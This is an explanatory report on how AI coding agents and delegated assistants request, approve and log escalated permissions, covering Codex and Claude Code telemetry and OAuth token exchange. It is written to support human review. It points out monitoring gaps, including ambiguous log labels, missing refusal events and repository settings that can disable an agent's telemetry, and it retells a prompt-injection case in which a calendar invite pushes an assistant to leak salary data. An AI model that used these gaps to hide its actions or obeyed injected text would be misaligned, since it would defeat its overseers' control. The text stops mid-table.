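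A Canadian case shows that some of the three conditions can hold when others fail. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Case of Note* on Decision 260 describes a public hospital that learned of suspicious activity on one patient's chart. A targeted audit then found that a physician had opened nearly 4,000 charts without authorisation, from a remote workstation outside working hours, and that none of the patients were under the physician's care. The log identified the physician, so the second condition held. But the hospital began its review only after the alert, when the physician had already opened thousands of charts. It could respond with privacy training but could not undo the reading.

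The physician said the access was for educational purposes and had believed it was allowed. A log does not deter people who think they are following the rules. In such cases, telling users the limit before they gain access may help more than logging the access afterwards.

Hospitals can still be right to use break-glass access even though they can't reverse a disclosure, because a patient may die if the system refuses a legitimate request in an emergency. The argument for the override is that a wrongful refusal, which can also be irreversible, would do more harm than the occasional wrongful access. It is much weaker when a ten-minute delay would harm nobody. An organisation that adopts optimistic security for convenience rather than for emergencies therefore has more reason to insist on all three conditions.

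### Keeping the log out of the actor's reach

This kind of review depends on an intact log. Anyone with root access to a machine can usually alter or delete the logs on it, including a Kubernetes audit file on the API server's own disk. The first protection is therefore to send each entry promptly to another system, where the first machine's administrator has no rights.

Users normally can't interfere with the logging software before an escalation, but afterwards they may be able to stop it or make it write false entries. The record of the escalation is therefore the most valuable one to send to another machine, and the system should send it before granting the extra rights. If an unexplained gap follows that entry, a reviewer at least knows where to start investigating.

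The receiving system can use *append-only* storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions. This protects the log only from people who cannot turn the restriction off. Sending entries to another system achieves little if the same administrator controls both, so organisations usually need to put a different person or team in charge of the log.

*Hash chaining* helps reviewers detect a change that someone has managed to make. A cryptographic hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same value. For log entries *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ and so on, the system stores with each entry a hash of the entry joined to the previous hash:

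*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here ‖ means "joined to", and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose a log has these three entries:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | 09:00, Alice becomes root | *h*₁ = *H*(*h*₀ ‖ *e*₁) |
| *e*₂ | 09:04, Alice copies the payroll file | *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂) |
| *e*₃ | 09:10, Alice leaves the root shell | *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃) |

If Alice changes "copies the payroll file" to "reads a help page", the entry no longer produces *h*₂, and anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. They will also notice if she removes the entry, because *e*₃ then follows *e*₁ and no longer produces *h*₃.

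But Alice can also recalculate the chain. If she can write to the whole log, she can change *e*₂ and compute new values for *h*₂ and *h*₃, leaving a consistent chain. She could also cut off the last two entries, since the first one alone is a valid chain. A hash chain therefore protects the log only if someone else holds a recent hash. If a separate system received *h*₃ at 09:10, Alice's new value will not match it. Copying the latest hash elsewhere protects every earlier entry and involves much less data than copying the whole log.

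If the system sends out its latest hash once an hour, an intruder can alter up to an hour of entries without causing a mismatch. Sending the hash after every entry closes most of that gap but makes logging depend more on the network.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an entry that the software never wrote, or show that an entry was true when written. If Alice replaces the logging program after she becomes root, the new program can add false entries with valid hashes. A mismatch shows that someone changed the log but not what the original entry contained, so recovering the original requires a full copy that Alice could not reach.

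## How coding agents request and record escalated permissions, 2025 and 2026

An approval prompt in OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code resembles a hospital's break-glass override, except that a person or another program grants the exception, not the agent that asks for it. Both products can export records of these decisions through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to another system.

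Each product logs one event for a permission decision and another for the result of the tool call. Neither product's decision event shows whether the action needed the permission it received. Both companies changed their decision events during 2026, so a reviewer has to know which software version wrote a record.

### Codex: a sandbox and an approval policy

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. The *sandbox mode* determines what a command can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and the *approval policy* determines when Codex must ask before it acts.

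For a folder under version control, Codex recommends a sandbox mode called `workspace-write`, which lets commands write to the project folder and temporary directories but gives them no network access. A few paths inside the project stay read-only, including `.git`, where Git keeps the project's history. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* warns that `git commit`, which saves changes to that history, may therefore need approval to run outside the sandbox. Programmers run that command many times a day, so an escalation in a Codex log is often routine.

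The approval policy has four main settings:

| Approval policy | When Codex asks |
|---|---|
| `untrusted` | before any command that is not a known-safe read |
| `on-request` | when an action needs more than the sandbox allows, such as network access |
| `granular` | for the kinds of request the user has chosen; Codex rejects the others automatically |
| `never` | never; Codex does what it can inside the sandbox |

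A user can combine any approval policy with any sandbox mode. With the `never` policy and `workspace-write` mode, a command that needs the network fails. The option `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short, removes both layers. The agent's baseline then includes everything the user's account can do, so a reviewer applying the dependence test will find no escalations in that session, even if the agent did damage.

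### Asking to leave the sandbox

A Codex model can ask for wider rights for one command. The process has four steps:

1. The model writes a tool call with the command, a request to run it outside the sandbox and a short justification.
2. Codex checks the request against the approval policy and any rules the user has saved.
3. If the policy calls for a decision, the user sees the command and the justification, and then approves or refuses.
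4. If the user approves, Codex runs the command without the sandbox and returns the output to the model.

In 2025, the request was a yes-or-no parameter called `with_escalated_permissions`. Codex later replaced it with `sandbox_permissions`, which can take more than two values. A simplified call looks like this:

```json
{
  "command": "npm install express",
  "sandbox_permissions": "require_escalated",
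  "justification": "Do you want to download express from the npm registry?"
}
```

The justification is useful because it gives the purpose of the escalation, which operating-system logs almost never contain. But the model writes it before the command runs, and nothing in the process checks whether it is accurate.

The model can also try the command in the sandbox first. If it fails, the next step depends on the approval policy. Under `on-request`, the model normally reads the error and makes a second tool call that asks for escalation, so a reviewer of the log sees separate identifiers for the failed and successful attempts. Under some other policies, including an older one called `on-failure`, Codex itself offers to run the same call again without the sandbox, and both attempts share one identifier.

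The user can approve a single call or approve matching calls for the rest of the session. Session approval saves time during repetitive work, but the user doesn't review each later call.

#### Automated review

A user or administrator can have another agent answer the requests by setting `approvals_reviewer` to `auto_review`. According to OpenAI, this agent reviews only actions that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox or a blocked network connection. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without this review.

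The reviewer's policy is to check for commands that would send private data out, search for credentials, permanently weaken security or destroy something. The reviewer denies critical-risk actions and allows a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authorisation and no deny rule matches. If the review crashes or times out, Codex does not run the action.

Automated review does not move the sandbox boundary, so it does not affect the dependence test. A download that needs an exception to the sandbox depends on that exception whether a person or a program granted it. Who granted it matters a great deal for accountability, however, because a program's approval is not evidence that any person saw the command.

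### What Codex records

Codex exports nothing until someone turns telemetry on. Its two permission-related events then contain these fields:

| Event | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `codex.tool_decision` | `tool_name` | the tool that the model called |
| | `call_id` | an identifier for the call |
| | `decision` | approved, approved for the session, denied or aborted |
| | `source` | who or what decided |
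| `codex.tool_result` | `tool_name`, `call_id` | the same as above, so a reviewer can join the two events |
| | `arguments` | the tool call's parameters |
| | `duration_ms` | how long the call took |
| | `success` | whether the tool reported success |
| | `output` | text that the tool returned |

Every event also has common fields, including the conversation identifier, the model, the software version and the user's OpenAI account (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*). These identify the session and the account the agent worked for.

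At first, the `source` field had two values, one for configuration and one for the user. When automated reviewers were introduced, Codex logged their approvals under the user's label. A change to the Codex source code in March 2026 gave automated reviewers their own label. In older logs, "user" may therefore mean that a program approved the command. In June 2026, OpenAI's public guides still described the field as a choice between configuration and user.

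The `decision` field does not show which permission Codex granted. Under the `untrusted` policy, Codex asks the user to approve the command itself, which may then run inside the sandbox, but the event has the same form as an approval to leave the sandbox. A saved rule can also let a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt, in which case Codex records configuration as the source.

The reviewer can usually resolve this from the `arguments` field of the result event, `codex.tool_result`. The field holds the call as the model wrote it, so it should include the request for escalation and the justification. The result event is therefore more informative about privilege than the event whose name suggests that it records privilege.

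Codex also records a session's starting permissions, which few of the older systems did. The `codex.conversation_starts` event includes the sandbox and approval policy. If the sandbox was set to `workspace-write` with network access off, a reviewer knows that a later download needed an exception. But a user can change the settings mid-session with `/permissions`, so the starting policy may be out of date by the time of the action.

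### Claude Code: rules, modes and an optional sandbox

Claude Code uses permission rules and a *permission mode* to decide whether to run most tool calls. A rule allows or denies tools or commands, or makes Claude Code ask the user about them. The mode applies to calls that no rule covers. In `default` mode Claude Code asks the user, in `acceptEdits` it accepts file edits, and in `bypassPermissions` it skips the prompts.

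In March 2026, Anthropic introduced *auto mode* as a research preview. In this mode, a classifier model handles many of the permission prompts that a person used to answer. It allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those that look destructive or suspicious. From 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except where users or organisations had set their own default.

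Claude Code also has an optional sandbox for shell commands. If a restriction causes a sandboxed command to fail, the model can call the Bash tool again with `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` set to true, which serves the same purpose as Codex's `require_escalated`. The second call goes through the ordinary permission process, and an administrator can disable this option by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false`. The Bash tool has a `description` parameter for what the command does, but no separate parameter for why it should run outside the sandbox.

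### What Claude Code and Cowork record

Anthropic documents three Claude Code events that matter here:

| Event | Main fields |
|---|---|
| `tool_decision` | tool name, `tool_use_id`, `decision` (accept or reject), `source` |
| `tool_result` | tool name, `tool_use_id`, `success`, duration, error category, `decision_source` |
| `permission_mode_changed` | `from_mode`, `to_mode`, `trigger` |

The result event repeats the source of the decision, so a reviewer can often do without the decision event. But Claude Code writes a result event only if the tool ran, so only the decision event, of the three, records a refused call.

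The `source` field is more detailed than Codex's and has six values. `user_reject` marks a call the user refused by answering "No", and `user_abort` marks one refused because the user dismissed the prompt without answering. An ordinary "Yes" gives `user_temporary`, and "Yes, and don't ask again" gives `user_permanent`. `hook` means that one of the operator's hooks decided, and `config` covers everything else.

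Claude Code uses the value `user_temporary` both for a one-time approval and for access that the user grants for the rest of the session on a prompt to read or edit a file.

Anthropic's Cowork, an agent in the Claude desktop app for office tasks as well as code, exports events with much the same structure. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Monitoring* listed the same six sources for Cowork and no field for the classifier, so a reviewer could not tell the classifier's decisions from those made by a rule.

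That changed in the autumn. In its changelog for Claude Code, Anthropic (2026) lists two new fields in `tool_decision`, dated 15 October. The first, `permission_mode`, gives the mode. The second, `classifier_verdict`, appears when the classifier decided the call. For Cowork, Anthropic defines four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Did the action run? |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | the classifier approved the call | yes, unless something else stopped it |
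| `block` | the classifier blocked it, or in some cases the check failed partway | no |
| `no_verdict` | the check ran but gave no usable answer | no |
| `unavailable` | the check could not run or finish | no |

Only the `block` count helps a reviewer estimate how often the agent tried something dangerous, and even that count will include some technical failures. The last two verdicts reflect the classifier's reliability more than the agent's behavior.

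The `source` value stays `config` when the classifier decides. Dashboards built before October will therefore keep working, but they will count the classifier's approvals as configuration until someone adds the new field.

### One package installation in both products

Suppose a user asks each agent to add the web library `express` to a project. The agent runs `npm install express`, which downloads the library from the npm registry and writes it to the project folder. The sandbox allows writing to the folder but blocks the download.

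In this example, Codex uses `workspace-write` with `on-request`. Claude Code runs in its default mode with its sandbox on, and its settings allow sandboxed commands without a prompt. Both agents try the command in the sandbox first (call A), and the user then allows a second attempt outside it (call B).

| Step | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The settings allow a sandboxed attempt | `codex.tool_decision`: call A, approved, source configuration | `tool_decision`: call A, accept, source `config` |
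| The download fails | `codex.tool_result`: call A, connection error in the output | `tool_result`: call A, `success` is false, with an error category |
| The user allows an attempt outside the sandbox | `codex.tool_decision`: call B, approved, source user | `tool_decision`: call B, accept, source `user_temporary` |
| The installation succeeds | `codex.tool_result`: call B, success, with the escalation request in the arguments | `tool_result`: call B, `success` is true, `decision_source` is `user_temporary` |

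The failed attempt is good evidence that call B depended on the extra rights. If the model had immediately requested permission to leave the sandbox, only the last two rows would exist, and the reviewer would have to infer from the baseline whether the command needed the network.

The Codex log shows which command ran and that the agent requested escalation for it. The default Claude Code log shows only that one Bash call failed and that the user approved another. That log would contain the same four events if a test had failed in the sandbox and the user had then approved an unrelated command.

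If the administrator sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`, Claude Code adds the missing information. The decision event for call B would then include:

```
tool_name: Bash
decision: accept
source: user_temporary
tool_parameters:
  full_command: npm install express
  dangerouslyDisableSandbox: true
```

The last line is the closest thing in Claude Code's log to a record of privilege use. It shows that the command ran without the sandbox, but not whether it needed to. The desktop app's own Bash tool omits this parameter even when details are turned on.

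#### The same command under other settings

The logged events depend on the settings. If a Codex user has turned on network access for the sandbox, the command needs no escalation. The first attempt succeeds without a prompt, and the log records configuration as the source. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can install packages with network access before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline by default. If an organisation installs `express` during setup, the agent doesn't need to escalate to install it.

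If a Claude Code user has not turned on the sandbox, the first attempt can download the package as soon as the user says "Yes". The log contains one decision and one result, with the source `user_temporary`. The call exceeded the agent's rules but not any technical limit, because no sandbox restricted the command's network access. Without command details, these two events look the same as those for a call that left the sandbox.

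In auto mode, the classifier may approve the installation. On a current version, the decision event has `source` set to `config`, `permission_mode` set to `auto` and `classifier_verdict` set to `allow`. On a version from September 2026, the event would have only `source` set to `config`, just as it would if an administrator had allowed every `npm` command a year earlier.

### What "config" can mean

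The `config` value causes the most trouble for anyone looking for escalations in Claude Code's log. According to Anthropic, it covers decisions based on any of the following, and the event does not indicate which one applied:

- project settings or a rule in the user's own settings
- an organisation's managed policy
- command-line options that allow or disallow tools
- the active permission mode
- a grant that the user made earlier in the same interactive session
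- the fact that a tool is inherently safe

Some `config` events reflect baseline permissions and others reflect escalations. An inherently safe tool needs no grant, and a standing rule applies before the agent asks for anything, so both belong to the baseline. A grant made earlier in the session is an escalation because the user extended the agent's rights during the work. Approval by the classifier is also an escalation, for a single call. A filter that treats every `config` event as ordinary will miss all of these escalations.

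Suppose Alice lets Claude Code edit files in a folder outside the project for the rest of the session. The event for the first edit has the source `user_temporary`. If the agent then edits 40 more files there, those events have the source `config`. All 41 edits depended on Alice's grant, but the log shows this only for the first. A `sudo` log has the opposite problem, because it also includes commands that ran with elevated privilege but didn't need it.

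A permanent approval is harder to classify. If Alice chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for `npm install`, Claude Code saves an allow rule. The first call depended on her decision, but later calls fall within the baseline, which now includes that rule. A reviewer looking for actions that broke the current rules can ignore the later calls, but one tracing how the agent's rights have grown needs the `user_permanent` event and every later call that relied on it. `config` does not link those calls to the event.

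#### Different labels in non-interactive sessions

Claude Code can also run non-interactively, for example when a script starts it with the `-p` option. In these sessions, and in programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, every call that matches a saved approval has the source `user_permanent`. In an interactive session, calls after the first that match the saved approval have the source `config`.

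| How the call was allowed | Interactive session | `-p` or Agent SDK session |
|---|---|---|
| The user says "Yes" once | `user_temporary` | `user_temporary` |
| A later call matches a session grant | `config` | `user_temporary` |
| The user says "Yes, and don't ask again" | `user_permanent` | `user_permanent` |
| A later call matches that saved rule | `config` | `user_permanent` |

The labels for non-interactive sessions usefully preserve the link to a person's choice, but they also make it look as if a person made a decision when the software only matched a rule. An organisation that counts interactive and non-interactive sessions together could find more "user" approvals in its overnight scripts than in its programmers' daytime work, even though no one was present to approve the scripts' actions.

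Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded a refusal as `user_reject` when the permission request itself failed, for example because the program that should have answered returned an invalid result. It now records these refusals as `config`, so a rise in `config` refusals after an upgrade may come from failed requests that were previously recorded as user rejections.

#### Narrowing it down

A reviewer can often combine several records to work out what `config` meant. The tool name helps because a call to read a project file is probably inherently safe. An earlier `user_temporary` event for the same tool suggests a session grant. The new `permission_mode` field shows whether the agent was in `bypassPermissions`, in which case nearly any call could have gone through without a rule.

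Before 15 October, the reviewer had to track the permission mode through `permission_mode_changed` events. These events record only changes, so a session that starts in auto mode and stays there may produce none. Starting in auto mode was the default for many users for the two months after 14 August.

A missing verdict is also ambiguous, because auto mode doesn't send every call to the classifier. According to Anthropic's release note for the `autoMode.classifyAllShell` setting, auto mode without the setting sends only shell commands that match patterns for arbitrary code execution. If a command in such a session has no verdict, a rule may have allowed it, or auto mode may never have sent it to the classifier.

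Anthropic keeps a more specific record in Managed Agents, its service for running agents on hosted infrastructure. It describes an event field that contains the permission policy behind each decision (always allow, always ask or auto) and, for auto, the classifier's judgement. Rules in Claude Code can come from many more places, so a complete record there would need more than three values. Even a short label, such as "rule", "session grant" or "safe tool", would let a reviewer separate most escalations from the baseline.

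According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code added an event called `claude_code.safety_event` on 21 October 2026. It recorded any tool call that Claude Code's controls, including permission rules, hooks, the sandbox and auto mode, had blocked, returned or held for a prompt. The event came closer to what a reviewer needs because it recorded the refusal half of the dependence test, which a decision event leaves out. Claude Code stopped sending it on 27 October, and the changelog gives no reason.

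### Hidden commands

Claude Code leaves commands out of its events by default because a shell command can contain a password, a customer's name or the address of a private server, and the log may go to people who have no right to see them. But a permission record is hard to use without the command. If a team's log has 3,000 accepted Bash calls in a week, the reviewer can't tell which ones installed a package and which deleted a database.

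Turning details on for everyone solves the reviewer's problem, but it copies all that text into the log. Claude Code's traces, separate records of how long each step took, can give reviewers some information about a command without its full text. Anthropic lists two trace fields that do not need the details setting. For `npm install express`, `bash_argv0` would be `npm` and `bash_command_class` would be `package_manager`. The values come from a fixed list, so they can't contain a secret.

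These fields are too coarse to show whether a command needed escalation. Running a project's tests with `npm test` produces the same two values as an installation, though the tests often need no network access. The traces are also in beta and off by default. A reviewer could still use them to pick out perhaps a few hundred calls to examine, then ask the programmers about those calls or read the session transcripts.

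Cowork has its own setting on each device, `otlpContentCapture`, that controls which details are sent. With nothing selected, current versions send only metadata, but Anthropic warns that some older versions send prompts and tool details if the setting is absent. The metadata can still identify the user because it includes the paths of connected folders and, for customers who use Anthropic's own service, the user's email address.

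When telemetry is on, Codex by default hides the user's prompts but includes an excerpt of each tool's output. If a command prints an access key, the key may end up in the log. An organisation that exports Codex events should restrict access to them as carefully as it does to its source code.

### Missing events

In 2026, a user reported that `tool_decision` events were missing when Claude Code ran with `-p` (issue 26059 in Claude Code's issue tracker). Logs matter most in these sessions because nobody is watching the screen. It is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed this.

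Anthropic's documentation suggests that non-interactive sessions should log these events. It describes the `source` values for such sessions in detail, and Anthropic states that the Agent SDK emits the same data as the command-line program because it runs that program. Documentation of the intended behaviour does not show that the fault is gone. An administrator can check in a few minutes by running one allowed and one refused command with `-p` and looking for both decisions in the log.

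If the fault is present, the reviewer loses little information about allowed commands, because each one still produces a `tool_result` event with its decision source. But a refused command produces no result, so the refusal would be missing from both of these events, and the reviewer would see no sign that the agent had attempted anything forbidden.

Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix for a similar fault in managed-settings hooks, which administrators install to enforce company rules. Before the fix, when one of these hooks refused a direct tool call, Claude Code did not log a `tool_decision` event. Logs from older versions therefore omit these refusals.

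Settings in a repository can also switch off part of an agent's log. A repository's settings file for Claude Code can turn off event export unless managed settings, a settings file given at startup or the surrounding environment fixes the value, though it cannot turn telemetry on or redirect it. An attacker who controls a repository could use this to hide what the agent does there. Codex ignores telemetry settings in project files, according to OpenAI. Organisations that use Claude Code can get the same protection by setting the log exporter in managed settings.

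Neither design ensures that the record of an escalation leaves the machine before the command runs. Codex sends events in batches and sends any remaining events when it shuts down. If a command outside the sandbox crashes the computer or kills the Codex process, the record of the command's approval could never be sent.

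## Delegated authority when agents act on remote services

When a coding agent runs a command on a laptop, the laptop can log both the approval and the result. But if an agent deletes a calendar entry or sends an email, another company's service often makes the final permission check and writes the record.

Suppose Alice lets an assistant use her work calendar. Its standing rules let it read events, but it has to ask before changing one. It asks to delete Thursday's budget meeting, and Alice approves. The assistant sends the request with an *access token*, a string of data that the calendar service accepts as proof of Alice's rights. The service might log this:

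```
user=alice  action=events.delete  event=4471  result=success
```

The entry would be identical if Alice had deleted the meeting herself. It doesn't show that a program made the request, or that Alice first had to widen what the program could do. The deletion depended on elevated privilege relative to the assistant's standing rules, but not relative to Alice's own account. The calendar service can't compare the deletion with the assistant's rules because it has no copy of them.

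A reviewer who has the assistant's log could look for an approval at about the time of the calendar change. This is unreliable if Alice and the assistant both changed the calendar that morning, and the calendar company probably can't see the assistant's log.

In a blog post by Fisher, *Back to the Future* (2026), NIST warned that sharing a user's credentials with an agent makes it hard to establish who carried out an action, according to @IT's Japanese news report *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. For financial transactions and medical records, this can be a legal problem as well as a security one.

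When an agent has its own account, the log may not show whom the agent was acting for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) examined the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service in which each agent runs under an AWS role. Every call is attributable to that role, but nothing in it identifies the person the agent is working for.

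The term *attribution gap* has been used for requests that have valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

### Token exchange and the `act` claim

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without knowing their password. An *authorization server* issues the program an access token, which usually has a *scope*, a list of the kinds of operation it allows. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a published internet standard also known as RFC 8693, define a way to trade one token for another. An exchange for Alice's assistant would work like this:

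1. The assistant sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which represents Alice.
2. It also sends an *actor token*, which identifies the assistant.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the assistant may act for Alice.
4. If so, the server issues a new token, which it can limit to one service and a few operations.

The actor token is optional, but leaving it out changes what the calendar service can log. With only a subject token, the result is *impersonation*, where the new token identifies Alice alone and the service can't distinguish the assistant from her. If the request includes both tokens, the standard allows the server to issue a token that names both Alice and the assistant, but doesn't require it. This is *delegation*, in which the assistant keeps its own identity and acts as Alice's representative.

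If it does, the token's contents might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example",
  "exp": 1793200000,
  "sub": "alice@shop.example",
  "scope": "calendar.read calendar.write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agents.shop.example/assistant-7"
  }
}
```

Each line is a *claim*. `iss` is the server that issued the token, `aud` is the service that should accept it, and `exp` is the time the token expires. The outer `sub` (subject) is Alice, whose rights the token conveys. The `act` (actor) claim identifies the assistant using those rights.

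The calendar service can copy these claims into its log. It should not copy the token itself, because anyone who reads the log might be able to use it.

| What the service logs | Token names only the user | Token names user, agent and scope |
|---|---|---|
| User | alice | alice |
| Actor | none | assistant-7 |
| Scope | none | `calendar.read calendar.write` |
| Operation | delete event 4471 | delete event 4471 |
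| What a reviewer can conclude | Alice, or some program with her token, deleted the event | assistant-7 deleted the event for Alice, with a token that allowed changes |

The fuller record resembles a Linux audit entry with both a login identity and an effective identity. It still shows the rights the assistant held, not the rights it used, because the scope would be the same if the assistant had only read the calendar. A service could also log the scope the operation required, much as Google Cloud logs each permission it checks. A reviewer would then know that the deletion used `calendar.write`, but not whether the assistant normally had it.

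### Putting the escalation in the token

The service can record more if the token reflects the assistant's limits. Suppose the assistant's ordinary token allows only reading, and when Alice approves, the authorization server issues a second token that also allows writing.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools, has a procedure that fits this design. According to Surapani and colleagues, its July 2026 revision includes a *step-up* flow, in which a program starts with a narrow scope and asks for a wider one when a service refuses an operation for lack of scope. For the budget meeting, the sequence would be:

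| Step | Scope of the token | Result at the calendar service | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant tries to delete the meeting | read | refused, insufficient scope | the baseline did not allow the deletion |
| Alice approves and the authorization server issues a wider token | read and write | no request yet | the escalation |
| The assistant tries again | read and write | success | the deletion depended on the wider scope |
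| The assistant reads Friday's events | read and write | success | nothing new, since the narrow token would have been enough |

The service's own log contains both results that the dependence test requires, the refusal and the later success. A command that fails in a sandbox and then succeeds outside it provides the same kind of evidence. But as the last row shows, the log becomes less informative if the assistant keeps using the wider token, because every later read then looks as privileged as the deletion.

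The assistant could avoid this by keeping the narrow token for ordinary work and using the wider one only when necessary. Token exchange allows this because it does not by itself invalidate the input tokens. The authorization server could also limit the wider token's lifetime to a minute or two, reducing the damage if someone stole it.

None of this helps if the assistant has a token with write access from the start and relies on its own software to ask Alice first. The service then never refuses anything and has no record of her approval. Many agents probably work this way, because asking for every scope at sign-in is simpler and interrupts the user less.

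### Several agents in a row

If the assistant hands the job to a scheduling agent, another exchange can add that agent to the token. The new actor goes on the outside, and the earlier one moves inside it:

```json
"sub": "alice@shop.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "https://agents.shop.example/scheduler-2",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agents.shop.example/assistant-7" }
}
```

A reviewer who reads the chain from the inside out can see that Alice's assistant passed the task to the scheduler, which made the request. Jones and colleagues specify that a service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. Those actors are listed only for information, which is still useful in an audit trail.

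The chain of `act` claims does not record how rights changed from one agent to the next. Each claim only identifies an actor, so a reviewer can see the final token's scope but not the scope each earlier agent had. If the scheduler obtained wider rights than the assistant had, the token would not show it.

A service also cannot count on receiving the whole chain. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain over successive exchanges. They propose six sets of rules, some of which are designed to disclose only part of the chain.

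*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications also lack a consistent way to classify actors. In the token exchange standard's examples, one actor is an administrator and others are services. A log that copies the `act` claim therefore shows that someone or something acted for Alice, but a reviewer may need a separate list of accounts to tell whether the actor was an AI agent. Both documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards.

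### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Other proposals from 2026 concern the agent's log rather than its token. The most detailed is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that defines a common record format for AI agents. The current version, 01, is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. The draft is not an adopted standard, and the IETF's page for its first version listed it as an individual submission, with no IETF group responsible for it.

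For the deleted meeting, the main fields of a record might be:

```json
{
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:assistant-7.shop.example",
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "events.delete",
    "parameters_hash": "5c1f...",
    "authorization": "bearer_token"
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L2",
  "record_phase": "post_execution"
}
```

Several of these field names suggest more information about privilege than the fields contain. The optional `authorization` field records the type of credential, here a *bearer token*, which works for whoever presents it. The field does not record the token's scope. The trust level, from L0 to L4, describes how well other parties have verified the agent's identity, so an agent with almost no rights could still have a high level.

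The format also has an `escalation` action type, but it means handing a decision to a person or a more senior system. If Alice approved the deletion, an `escalation` record could show that the agent asked her without showing that it then received extra rights. A reviewer who searched for `escalation` to find privilege-dependent actions would get the wrong records.

More surprisingly, Sharif also omits a field for the person on whose behalf the agent acts, here Alice, although every record must identify the agent. An optional field can identify someone who intervened in an action, preferably by a role or pseudonym. An organisation could add its own field for Alice's identity, but another company's software might not recognise it.

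Other parts of the draft would help a reviewer reconstruct an escalation. The first record of a session should list the enabled tools, which gives a rough baseline. A refused action can have a reason code, such as `CAPABILITY_NOT_GRANTED` when the agent lacks the necessary permission. If the same action succeeds later in the session, its success probably depended on something that changed in between.

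Sharif also added rules in August for writing records. High-risk systems must record the authorisation decision before any action that changes something outside the agent, then write another record with the result. At trust level L2 and above, a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, should write the records. These rules reduce the risk of losing an approval record in a crash.

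Reviewers would have to check `record_phase` when reading the `outcome` field, because "success" means that the agent had permission to proceed if the record was written before the action, and that the action worked if it was written afterwards. A search for successful payments that ignored `record_phase` could count the same payment twice, or count one that never went through.

### Recording the decision as well as the credential

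Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and proposed logging a broader set of information. The log would include the task the person gave, the chain of people and agents, the scope and token claims, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the state of the delegation chain at the time of the call. It would also include the policy decision, with the rule that matched and the approval status.

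The rule and the approval status are the most useful fields for finding escalations. If the log shows that a rule required approval for deletions and that Alice gave it, a reviewer knows that the agent could not have made the deletion under its standing rules alone. The proposal has no field that records this directly. It also describes what to log but not an exact format, so two products that follow it could produce records that are hard to compare.

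The review describes an example in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a hidden instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. Misled, the assistant tries to look up the salary and then to send an email. The policy software refuses both requests because the user delegated only the right to read the calendar and the requests came from untrusted text. It records each decision, and the user can confirm the refusal, narrow the scope or approve the action once.

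The same example shows why the remote service can't do this job alone. A check at the email service would show a valid token and an outside recipient, but not the invitation that prompted the message. The service would have to block all outside email or let this message through. Software close to the agent can trace where the request came from, but an agent that calls the service by another route can bypass it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places. They did not test the example on a running system.

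Another 2026 draft on the IETF site describes an architecture for connecting intent, delegation, authorisation and execution across separate audit records. Someone investigating the deleted meeting would need roughly this, since Alice's request, her approval and the deletion may each be in a different company's log.

### NIST's project on agent identity

In NIST's February draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how organisations could make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way, and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation. They also asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will require. This is a harder version of the baseline problem that the Norwegian hospitals faced.

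The paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, NIST published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practice guide.

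@IT reports that NIST warned in an August post of approval fatigue, in which users who see too many prompts start accepting them by reflex, and that this can weaken accountability. As one alternative, NIST described a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. Such a plan could also make escalations easier to define by providing a written baseline. If the log included the plan, a reviewer could compare each action with it instead of reconstructing the agent's rules from scattered settings.

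The table compares the proposals by what they would tell a reviewer about the deleted meeting.

| Proposal | Identifies Alice? | Identifies the agent? | Rights held | Use of extra rights |
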